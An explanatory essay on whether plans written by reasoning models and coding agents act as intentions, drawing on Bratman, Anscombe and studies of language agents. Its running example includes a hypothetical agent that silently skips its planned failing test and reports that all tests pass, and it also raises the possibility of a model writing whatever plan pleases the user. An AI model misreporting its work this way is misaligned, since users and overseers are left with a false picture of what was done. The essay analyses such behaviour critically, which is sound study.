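# Whether written plans in reasoning models bind their later actions

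## What a written plan is, and what an intention is supposed to do

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. On a task with several steps, the chain of thought often contains a plan, a short statement of what the model will do and in what order. An agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools and sees the results. An agent that writes a plan therefore soon reaches the steps in it, and at each step it either follows the plan or does something else.

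People already rely on such plans. A programmer who reads one before letting an agent edit a codebase treats it as information about what will happen to the code. Whether that reliance makes sense depends partly on facts that experiments can establish, such as how often actions follow plans and whether deleting the plan would change the actions. It also depends on what kind of thing the plan is. When a person says "I'll book the train tonight", the sentence usually expresses a future-directed intention, a state of being settled on doing something later, which guides conduct and further reasoning until then. A model's plan uses the same kind of words. The model might have a state that guides its actions and reasoning in the same way, or the plan might be narration, meaning text that describes or predicts what the model does without helping to bring it about.

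### How a plan enters the loop

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be only a piece of a word). At each step it takes in its context, the text it can read at that moment, and computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage x₁, …, xₙ after a starting text c is therefore a product of single steps:

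P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A plan is one part of such a passage. The model writes it the same way it writes everything else, and the plan then becomes part of the context.

Acting works by the same mechanism. Some of what an agent writes has the form of a command, for instance to open a file or run a program. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, executes the command and pastes the output into the context. Let g be the task, p the plan, a₁, …, aₖ the actions so far and o₁, …, oₖ the outputs that came back. The next action is then a draw from

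P(aₖ₊₁ | g, p, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

and the full record of reasoning, actions and outputs on one task is the agent's trajectory.

The plan has no special status in that expression. It appears to the right of the bar, along with the task, the error messages and any comments in the files. Training may well have taught the model to give plans a lot of weight, since human writing is full of plans that people then carried out, and training that rewards finished tasks presumably favours models that keep track of what they are doing. However strong that learned tendency is, the basic loop has no part that compares the next action with the next line of the plan and blocks a mismatch.

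The loop also doesn't store the plan anywhere else. In the standard design, everything a model carries from one word to the next can be computed from the text in its context. If the harness removes the plan from that text, the model also loses whatever it had worked out from the plan, apart from traces in what it wrote afterwards. Some harnesses keep the plan as a to-do list and paste it back in at intervals, while others cut older reasoning to save room.

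A small example will do for most of what follows. A user reports that a function for reading dates crashes when it receives an empty string. The coding agent writes: read the module, write a failing test, patch, run the test. (A failing test is one that fails on the faulty code. If it passes after the patch, the patch has done something.)

The agent might write those four steps in its chain of thought, where the user may never see them, or show them to the user as a message or a checklist. Either way, they are a self-written plan, one the model produced before acting. If the user typed them into the request, they are an instructed plan. One task can involve all of these, and they can disagree. For example, an agent could show the user a plan that includes a test while writing in its chain of thought that the test is probably unnecessary. Skipping the test would then conflict with the displayed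 plan but might match the private one exactly, so it matters which plan a researcher scores. A plan can also change category during a task. Once a user approves the agent's checklist, it is both self-written and instructed.

An audience makes a difference for people too. Will Bridewell, an AI researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, points out that people come under social pressure to keep to intentions they have announced, because others predict and plan based on them. His paper, *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), is about AI systems in general and reports no measurements of reasoning models. Still, a model may treat a plan it has shown to a user differently from one in its chain of thought.

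### Three meanings of "bind"

The claim that a plan binds an agent can mean that the plan helps cause the action, and that with a different plan the agent would have acted differently. On the standard theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out, something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like one in the same encyclopedia's *Intention* (2009). Someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, but the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, yet he did not shake intentionally.

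A similar case could arise with a language model. Suppose an agent's plan includes the line "leave the configuration file alone", and the mere mention of that file makes the agent more likely to open and edit it. If the agent then edited the file, the plan would have caused the edit, but the agent would not be carrying out its plan. So an experiment that finds that a plan affects an agent's actions has not yet shown that the plan guides them. For that, the effect has to come from what the plan says to do.

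"Bind" can also mean only that the actions match the plan. A match is the easiest thing to measure, since a researcher needs only the trajectory, but it is weak evidence of anything more. A well-trained coding agent might read the module, write a test, patch the code and run the test even without a plan. In that case, the match doesn't show that the plan influenced the agent's actions.

A contract binds in yet another sense, since it binds the person who breaks it as much as the person who keeps it. A plan binds an agent in this sense if the agent is answerable to it, meaning that the agent has to correct or explain any mismatch between its actions and the plan. Acting exactly as planned is neither necessary nor sufficient for being answerable to the plan.

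### What an intention adds to a desire

The most developed account of being settled on a future action is the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activities over time and with other people. He developed the theory in opposition to a simpler account, on which an intention is just a suitable pairing of a desire and a belief. On the simpler account, if I raise my arm to hail a cab, my intention consists only of wanting a cab and believing that raising my arm will get me one.

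Bratman thinks an account based only on desire and belief leaves something out, most clearly when the action lies in the future. A person can want to do something more than any alternative and still be deciding whether to do it. In the 1987 book, Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes, ones which we are disposed to retain without reconsideration", and adds that they serve as inputs to reasoning about means. (A pro-attitude is any attitude that favours doing something.) Many philosophers of action now hold that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs, though some still defend reductive accounts.

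*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) contains two observations that show how intentions differ from desires. First, people sometimes choose one of several options that their desires and beliefs favor equally. Their desires can stay the same after the choice, but they now act and plan on the basis of the option they chose. Second, desires can conflict without the person being irrational. Bratman can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even though he knows there isn't time for both. Intending to do both with the same knowledge would be a fault, because a person's intentions have to fit together into one plan that could succeed if their beliefs about the world are true.

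Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons to form intentions in advance rather than decide each thing as it comes up. First, deliberation takes time and effort, which are often scarce at the moment of action, so it helps to think beforehand and let the result stand. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which is hard if every question stays open until the last minute. Both reasons apply to some extent to a language model agent, since generating text takes time and compute, and the user waiting for its work has plans of their own. But these reasons only show that intentions would be useful to such an agent, not that it has any.

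Bratman's running example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His intention to take it leaves most details unsettled, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. There is an afternoon limousine, but he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering its price or comfort. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he decides to take a cab at six o'clock, then normally he will at least try to take one when he sees that it is six. In the meantime, he does not keep asking himself whether to go home on Sunday. He could reconsider, and some news should lead him to, but by default he treats the question as closed.

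The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that an intention about the future is like an interim report, a judgement of what seems best given what one now knows, with no particular claim to survive new information. Bratman objects that this view obscures the pressure to keep intentions stable. Once an intention is in place, other plans come to depend on it, so reconsidering it means reconsidering them too. The disagreement carries over fairly directly to language models. An agent that treats its own plan as an interim report will use it as one more piece of evidence about what to do, and will drop it whenever reconsideration favours something else. Such an agent may perform very well, but its plans would lack the stability Bratman describes.

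In a footnote to the 1984 paper, Bratman separates two uses of the word "plan". It can mean an abstract structure, something like a function from circumstances to actions, or it can be short for *having* a plan, which is a state of mind. Bratman's theory is about the state of mind. The four steps that the coding agent writes express a plan in the abstract sense, as anyone can verify by reading them, but it is a further claim that the agent has a plan in Bratman's sense.

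### When an agent may give up

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this kind of account in logic. They wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. They defined how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it may drop a goal.

A compact version of the definition, slightly altered from the original, appears in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*. An agent x has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when

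PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p) )

Here ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always from now on". The agent believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is now true, that p never will be, or that the reason q no longer holds. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it.

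That last clause excludes accidents, which Bridewell illustrates with a story. Amelia decides to give away her old winter coat but cannot find it. She gives up looking and takes a box of other things to the donation centre, unaware that her mother has already put the coat in the box. Amelia carried the coat where she wanted it to go, but she did not donate it intentionally. Similarly, a coding agent might issue a build command that happens to run the test, without registering that it had done so. A researcher checking off plan steps would count the step as done.

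For the coding agent, let p be that a failing test exists and q that the user wants the bug fixed. Under the definition, the agent may give up the goal of writing a failing test once it has written one, if it concludes that nobody could write one (perhaps because the project has no means of running tests and the agent cannot install any), or if the user withdraws the request. It may not give up the goal because the test is tedious to write or because patching straight away would be quicker.

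This definition is plainly too rigid to describe how people behave. Levesque and colleagues call an agent "fanatically" committed if it keeps a goal until it believes the goal achieved or impossible, with no further reason q, and they concede in a footnote that a better formalism would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority. The definition is more useful as a standard, because it specifies which departures need an excuse.

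In another example from the same paper, A is driving ahead to lead B home when he realises that he does not know where B lives. He now believes the goal is impossible, so he has to abandon it. If he and B have only private intentions, nothing stops him from speeding off without telling B. Levesque and colleagues conclude that acting together requires a further commitment. A partner who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible must replace it with the goal of letting the other know.

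The convoy story shows two ways an agent can depart from its plan. In an announced revision, the model states the change before or as it acts on it. In a silent departure, the model acts against the plan or omits part of it without saying that the plan has changed. It is arguable whether a user and a coding agent are acting together in Levesque's sense. The convoy is a poor comparison for a plan that the agent never showed to anyone, but a user who has approved a plan and expects a test is in much the same position as B.

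### The shopping list

Neither account explains why a departure from the plan should count as the agent's mistake rather than an inaccuracy in the plan. The classic answer comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which much of the modern philosophy of action builds on. Anscombe imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys.

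Suppose the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective's list says butter when the basket holds margarine, the detective has made the mistake and should correct his list. The two lists could be identical word for word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains, they differ in their role, which determines whether the mistake is in the list or in the action.

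Anscombe adds that this relation is the same whether the man wrote the list himself or got it from his wife. His own list expresses an intention and hers serves as an order, but in either case a mismatch between the list and what he buys is a mistake in the shopping. The same holds for plans an agent writes and plans it is given. An agent that treats a mismatch as its own error shows that it takes the plan as something to act on. This doesn't establish that the plan expresses its intention, because the agent might be treating it as an order, even one it wrote itself.

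The detective writes after the event, but a model writes its plan beforehand, so a plan that only narrates is more like a forecast by someone who knows the shopper's habits and writes "butter" in advance. Anscombe counts orders and expressions of intention as "predictions", along with estimates of the future, and she distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates by the kind of justification the speaker gives. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), a first-person statement about the future expresses an intention if the question "Why?", asking for a reason for acting, applies to it.

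A coding agent can write a forecast and an intention one after the other. "The build will take ten minutes" is a forecast and rests on evidence, for instance that the last build took ten minutes. "I will write a failing test first" needs a reason to write the test, for instance that a test that fails now will show whether the patch works. If the only support for the second sentence were that agents of this type generally write tests, it would be a forecast too.

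Later writers used the shopping list to illustrate "direction of fit", a supposed difference between beliefs, which should match the world, and desires, which the world should match. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Anscombe objects that the passage does not discuss beliefs, desires or other mental states. It concerns two ways of knowing what happens, one by recording it correctly and the other by doing what one set out to do. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, thinks the list bears most directly on knowing what one is *going* to do. Both points make the list a useful comparison for written plans. The comparison needs only a text, a course of action and a way of handling mismatches between them, and an observer can look for all three in an agent without first deciding whether it has a mind.

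### Six tests

Bridewell proposes using the functions of intention as target capabilities when evaluating AI systems, but warns that no list of these functions is complete. Six tests follow from the accounts above, each named separately because the evidence on reasoning models bears on some more than others.

*Settling* means that the model treats a question as decided once its plan has answered it. If it plans to write a test first, it should stop weighing whether to do so and reason from the assumption that it will. The clearest way to check this is to give the agent two equally suitable testing tools, let it choose one in its plan, and see whether it keeps that choice or decides again each time the matter comes up.

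*Guidance* requires that the plan's content cause the step when the step is due. It also requires the agent to monitor the result. In *Intention Is Choice With Commitment*, agents track whether their attempts succeed and are disposed to replan if an attempt fails. Bridewell's example is a robot that comes to a door it cannot open and looks for another way to its goal. To test for guidance, someone has to change the plan and see whether the action changes accordingly, since an agent whose action matches its plan might have done the same without it.

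A plan leaves out most details, and the test of *means* is whether the agent fills them in. For example, "Write a failing test" does not specify the file, the input or the correct behaviour for an empty string. A model passes if having the plan leads it to work out these details early enough to be useful. An agent does badly if it reaches "run the test" and only then discovers that it has no way of running tests. Because plans are incomplete, an extra action that fills in the plan, such as opening a second file to find out how the function is used, is not a departure from it.

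*Exclusion* concerns the options that a plan rules out. In Cohen and Levesque's example, an agent with a single egg cannot sensibly intend both to hard-boil it and to make an omelette with it. Similarly, the coding agent may spot an obvious one-line fix while reading the module. A plan to write the failing test first rules out making that fix immediately, and a model that meets this requirement will postpone the fix because of the plan. This is hard to establish from outside, because an agent that ignores an option might not have chosen it anyway. The informative cases are those in which the agent would have taken the option without a plan.

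A model can fail the test of *stability* in two ways. It can reconsider the whole matter after every tool output, or it can persist with a step that has become impossible. Bratman treats the second as irrational, since nobody can rationally intend what they believe they cannot do. A model passes if it keeps its plan after small surprises but not after serious ones. Exactly when an intention should be reopened is the subject of a separate theory. The text of the plan is trivially stable because it stays in the context until the harness removes it, but this is not evidence that the model's commitment is equally stable.

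*Answerability* is the shopping-list test. When its actions and plan disagree, a model passes if it either goes back to do what it left out or says that it has changed its plan and why. It should also be able to support the plan with reasons for acting. It fails if it quietly rewrites the checklist to match what it did, as the detective would correct his list.

An agent that edits its plan has not necessarily failed; whether it has depends on its reason for the edit. A shopper who finds that the shop has no butter may well cross it out and write "margarine". He changes the list because he has a reason to buy something else, while the detective changes his because the basket turned out to be different. An edit made before the action is more likely to be a change of mind, but timing is only a rough guide, since an agent can be slow to write down a revision that it made for good reasons.

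Matching is not one of the six tests, although most people would measure it first. It is relevant to several of them but settles none. The tests are also matters of degree, and people would not fully pass them either, since they forget errands and give up diets without deliberating about it. There is also no agreement that a system that passed all six would thereby have an intention. Some philosophers hold that intending to do something is, or includes, a kind of belief that one will do it, and on such theories the agent's expectations about its own conduct matter more than the list suggests. Bridewell cautions more generally that earlier "belief-desire-intention" AI systems had components that their designers labelled intentions, but that these captured only part of what people mean by the word.

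### The same plan carried on in three ways

The agent with the crashing date function has written its plan: read the module, write a failing test, patch, run the test.

In one continuation, it opens the module and sees that the function takes the first character of its input without checking whether the input is empty. It finds the project's test folder, writes a test that passes in an empty string and expects a clear error message, and confirms that the test fails. Then it adds the missing check and reruns the test, which passes. It has done everything in the plan, as well as several things the plan left open.

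In another continuation, the agent reads the module and then finds an old, disabled test for this exact case in the test folder. It writes that a suitable test already exists, so it will re-enable that one instead of writing a new one. It does so, sees the test fail, patches the function and runs the test again. This is an announced revision. The agent has dropped a step, but even Cohen and Levesque's strict definition allows this, because what the step was meant to produce already exists. A user who reads the trajectory knows what changed and can object.

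The agent might also read the module, patch the function immediately, run the project's existing tests and report that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. The report may be true, but those tests also passed before the patch because none of them tried an empty string, so they are no evidence that the patch works. The agent skipped the failing test it had planned to write and didn't say so. A user who saw the plan will probably believe that the project now has a test for this bug, and may not learn otherwise until the bug comes back.

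The agent in this last run may have departed from its plan without saying so for several reasons. It may have lost track of the step after a long file filled its context. It may have judged the test unnecessary and not written that down. Or it may have written the four steps only because agents tend to write such things at the start of a task. It is also unclear whether the plan guided the agent in the run that matched the plan, because an agent that patches bugs in this order by habit would have left the same trajectory. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to delete the plan or change a step in it, then rerun the agent from that point many times and see what it does.

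## The view that a plan which guides action is an intention

Suppose someone runs that experiment and finds that the agent writes a failing test when the plan includes "write a failing test", but usually goes straight to the patch when that line is deleted. Under functionalism, a long-standing view in the philosophy of mind, there would then be little doubt that the plan is an intention. Functionalism holds that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes and effects. An intention could therefore consist of firing neurons or of sentences in a text file, as long as it had the right causes and effects.

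Applied to written plans, this argument from functional role assumes that anything that plays the role of an intention is an intention, and that the written plan plays that role. The first premise is philosophical and the second is empirical. Defenders of the argument have worked mostly on the philosophical premise, and have focused more on beliefs and desires than on intentions.

### The agents of Smallville

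In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether an AI system could have a life that goes well or badly for it. The major theories of wellbeing tie it partly to mental states, so the two philosophers first argue that some existing systems have beliefs and desires. Their examples are language agents, in which a program adds memory and planning to a language model. Such an agent records its observations, beliefs, desires and plans as English sentences in files. The program gives these sentences their roles by specifying how the model uses them to decide what the agent does.

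Their main case is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent in the town starts with a short written biography that includes its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records whatever the agent observes in a file called the memory stream. The stream soon becomes long, so the language model (GPT-3.5) scores memories for importance and selects those relevant to the present situation. It then draws general conclusions from the memories, for example about the agent's values and friendships. Every day it writes a detailed plan based on the previous day's memories. The plan goes into the memory stream and shapes what the agent does, though the agent can revise it in response to new events.

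One agent's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then worked their answers into the arrangements.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories of belief and desire to this case. Dispositionalists hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent's behaviour fits that description. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. It would be hard to say what the conversations in this case had in common without attributing to the agent the goal of a party.

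Representationalism is stricter, because it requires inner states with content that cause the behaviour. In Jerry Fodor's version, these states must have causal powers and a meaning that one can assess against the facts, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in the memory stream meet all these conditions. Fodor believed that people think in an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language is English.

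They allow that some theories would give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to conscious experience as part of belief, so on his account an agent that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be a borderline case. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by their roles in the scientific theory of human cognition, so they might deny that a system with very different internal workings has those states.

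### From wanting to intending

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat plans in this argument as part of how the agent works and do not try to show that they are intentions. If an intention were only a suitable pairing of a desire and a belief, as on the account Bratman rejected, the party planner's beliefs and desires would be enough to give it intentions. Peter Carruthers opposes that account in *The Will*, arguing that cognitive science relies on a notion of intention that does not reduce to other states, often under the name "prospective memory". He also holds that intentions tend to sustain themselves by ruling out competing options and withstanding some temptation.

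The natural way to extend the argument to intentions is to copy its treatment of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best candidate for wanting something is having a sentence in the memory stream that begins "You desire that". The best candidate for intending to visit the café at nine might then be having "visit the café at nine" in the current plan. Bridewell notes that an agent has to store the results of its deliberation, because otherwise nothing would connect a plan made now with a later action. The memory stream stores those results, so the architecture already provides part of an intention's role.

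It takes more evidence to show that a plan fills the rest of an intention's role. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent must believe an outcome is possible to intend it, but not to wish for it. A plan's entry for nine o'clock should also make the agent decline an invitation to be somewhere else at nine. If the agent rewrites its day whenever it finds something slightly more attractive, the entry is closer to a scheduled preference than an intention. Smallville's agents can revise their plans during the day, but this ability alone doesn't show whether those plans are intentions or preferences.

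A plan's role is harder to identify in reasoning models than in Smallville. Smallville's code hands the plan back to the language model, whereas a coding agent's plan may simply sit in its context with everything else. A functionalist can accept this, since a role acquired in training is as good as a programmed one, but it takes experiments to discover that role. Even in Smallville, the code guarantees only that the model reads the plan, and whether it then acts on the plan depends on the model.

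### The coding agent's current plan

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply similar reasoning to coding agents. These agents break an objective into parts, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretationist would naturally describe this in terms of beliefs about the state of the codebase, a desire to satisfy the user's specification, and intentions, which they equate with "the current plan of action". They add that coding agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it, but they give no figures. They also argue that a human being who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires, in reply to the doubt that producing text is enough to count as acting.

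The agent with the crashing date function wants the bug fixed and believes that the function mishandles empty strings, but that desire and belief fit patching first as well as testing first. An observer who also knows the plan can predict which the agent will do first, and for an interpretationist that gain in prediction justifies attributing an intention.

Goldstein and Levinstein then raise several difficulties themselves. The agent's goals come from the user's prompt, so its supposed desires depend entirely on instructions. Current agents don't remember earlier sessions, so they build up no lasting set of beliefs. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods produce shallow behavioural tendencies that vary with the prompt, and no real deliberation about norms. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests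 all give the agent goals at once, with no clear ranking among them.

These difficulties mostly weaken the case for intention less than the case for desire. An electrician gets the goal of rewiring a house from the client but still intends to switch off the power first. Likewise, the user asked only for a fix, and the agent came up with the failing test. The lack of memory matters little for a plan that has to last ten minutes, and Smallville's agents do carry memories from one day to the next. Millière's point is more serious. If the agent's behaviour comes from a patchwork of tendencies, the tendency that produced "write a failing test" may not be the one in control when the test is due, and then nothing has settled whether the agent will write it.

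Goldstein and Levinstein think a related problem, instability, may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Slight changes in wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies.

One defence of this view is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this account, someone who asks a model for poetry on Monday and plays chess with it on Tuesday has dealt with two agents, and the one that plays chess has no interest in poetry. This works fairly well for plans, because a model normally writes a plan and carries it out in the same session. However, it accounts only for differences between sessions, and the context also changes within a session whenever the agent opens a file. If an irrelevant comment in one of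 those files were enough to make the agent abandon its plan, the defender would have to say that a new agent had replaced the old one partway through the task, and an agent that lasts for only one step cannot have intentions about later steps.

The other reply is that the model is stable underneath. It might behave differently in different sessions because it has one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe. On this reply, its changeable answers are evidence that it lies, not that it has no beliefs. This may preserve the claim that the model has a mind, but it makes the written plan worse evidence of what the model intends, because a model that says whatever will please the user may also write whatever plan will please. A defender of written plans as intentions therefore does better to argue that each session has its own agent.

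Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for research on whether models form coherent plans that persist when the prompt changes. They expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and can find out what its representations do.

### Intention-like states inside the model

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has tried to use that access to study intention. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* surveys five properties that philosophers associate with intentions and compares them with two kinds of representation in language models. Williams discussed the details in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*.

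The most basic property on Williams's list is a *directive function*, meaning that an intention is there to be acted on, like the shopper's list and unlike the detective's. Intentions vary in *distality*, or distance in time, from clicking one's fingers now to retiring in thirty years. They also vary in *abstraction*, from a dancer's exact movements to getting a well-paid job somehow. *Commitment* combines the tests of settling and stability, and *planning* combines those of means and exclusion. Williams does not treat the list as a definition. A state might have some of these properties, or have them to some degree, and he thinks saying which ones it has may be more informative than a yes or no on whether it is an intention.

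One of his candidates is the function vector, a pattern of internal activity that Eric Todd and colleagues identified. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model continues with "down". The researchers extracted the pattern responsible for finding opposites. When they inserted it while the model was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The pattern therefore seems both to represent a task and to make the model perform it.

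The other candidate is the output feature, an internal representation that pushes the model towards a particular output. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude completes a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and affected the words before it.

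Williams finds a fair range of distality and abstraction in both candidates. The output features also give good evidence of planning, because the end word constrains the words leading up to it. It is less clear whether either candidate has a directive function. Both cause the behaviour they represent, but some philosophers think a state has a function only if it exists because it had that effect in the past, as hearts exist because they pumped blood. Training that only rewards predicting the next word of existing text may not select a state for directing the model's own writing.

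The candidates resemble intentions least in commitment. At the end of the carrot line, representations of "habit" and "grab it" are active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influence the words that follow. Because the software draws each word at random, another run might end differently. Williams describes this as biasing the outcome without committing to it. He suspects that the problem may be fundamental, because these models always have many features active at once. He concludes in his abstract that language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

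Looking ahead of this kind is common. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) introduces simpler measures of it, applies them to rhyming and question answering, and finds it in models with as few as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. Few people would credit such models with intentions about the future on this basis alone, so commitment is all the more important in deciding whether a plan is an intention.

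Williams's candidates for intentions are internal activations, not written plans. Activations don't settle what the model will write, because each word is drawn at random, but that same draw may allow a written plan to settle something. Before the coding agent writes its plan, two testing tools may both be active as possibilities, just as "rabbit" and "habit" were. Once it has written the name of one, every later word depends on a context that contains that name and not the other. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a representation that functions as a commitment, and the written plan is an obvious place to look. The plan would still have to keep the agent to its chosen tool when the agent became inclined to switch.

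Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that any method of matching internal representations to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour. A behavioural definition of intention already exists.

### A definition that does not mention plans

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends their growth. By contrast, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were certain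 to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares policies, which are rules that give an agent's action in each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another that it could have followed, and U its total utility, a number for how good the result is by its own standards. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to some set of outcomes Y for which

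E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

where E is the expected value by the agent's own beliefs. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it makes the inequality true. This keeps side effects out. The full definition fixes the outcomes only in particular circumstances, subject to the same condition, so that an agent does not count as intending something that would have happened by luck.

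As an invented example, suppose the coding agent gains 10 from fixing the bug and 3 from the project having a test for the empty string, and loses 1 by writing the test. Following the plan yields 10 + 3 − 1 = 12, and patching without a test yields 10. If the project were certain to have the test anyway, patching alone would yield 13, which is at least 12, so the agent intends to cause the test to exist. The new test also makes the test suite take a second longer. If that delay were certain anyway, patching alone would still yield 10, which is less than 12, so the agent does not intend the delay.

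To judge whether the agent intends the fix itself, we have to compare acting with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 10 if the fix were guaranteed and 3 if the test were guaranteed, both less than 12. If both were guaranteed, it would be worth 13. The agent therefore intends both, as parts of a single reason for acting.

Nobody knows a language model's utilities or its beliefs about cause and effect, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. For the date function, this means putting a suitable test into the project before the agent starts. If the agent then doesn't write its own test, that is evidence that it had been writing one so that the project would have one. An agent that writes a duplicate may be following a habit, or may not have looked for an existing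 test. The agent that found the old, disabled test and re-enabled it did well by this standard.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original if the agent chooses the best policy under every change to its surroundings and switches policy only for a strict gain. They think GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful. In one demonstration, they told it to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

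Another demonstration shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Someone applying the test naively would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. The same could happen with a coding agent, because any text that guarantees an outcome also changes the model's input, which could itself change the model's behaviour.

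The definition does not require a written plan. Ward and colleagues apply it to agents that write nothing and have learned to play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. One agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another, trained with coins in many different places, changed its route to collect them, so it did intend to get the coin. By the same reasoning, a coding agent could intend to produce a test without having planned one, or could write "write a failing test" without intending to do so.

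Ward and colleagues also say that their notion is distinct from intentions for the future. Their model contains a single decision, the choice of a policy, and they count the agent as committed to its future actions because the policy already specifies them. Commitment is therefore true by definition, and the model can't represent an agent that plans to write a test and then decides against it. That would require at least two decisions, one that produces the plan and a later one that the plan can influence, and they leave multiple decisions to future work. Their definition can be used to identify what the agent was trying to achieve when it wrote the test, but someone who thinks the plan is the intention still has to show that the agent wrote the test because of the plan.

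### What should happen if the view is right

The view can be tested, because if the plan is the intention, changing the plan should change the action. The most informative changes concern choices that the task leaves open. Suppose the agent's plan names one of two equally good testing tools, and an experimenter swaps the name before the agent continues. The agent should now use the other tool and work out the details that this tool needs. If it goes back to the original tool, something other than the written plan determined the choice. Changes that make the plan foolish, such as having the agent delete the module it was supposed to repair, are less informative, because a person with such an intention would also reconsider it.

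Departures from the plan should also follow a pattern. The agent should drop the failing test more readily in the cases that Cohen and Levesque's definition excuses, and should otherwise keep to it. If agents skip the test about as often when nothing has changed as when a test already exists, the plan is not playing the role that this view assigns to it. Strictly, the view requires only that departures respond to reasons, and an agent might respond to a good reason without writing it down. But a written plan guides later steps by staying in the context. If the agent drops a step without updating the plan, every later step starts from an outdated plan, and the user is left with one too. An agent that coordinates its work through the plan should therefore tend to record the change and the reason for it.

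## The view that a written plan only narrates

Deleting the line "write a failing test" might instead have no effect on how often the agent writes the test, in which case the line would have been narration. That would not be very surprising, because a model learns from human writing how people announce what they are about to do, and so could produce convincing plans whatever later determined its actions.

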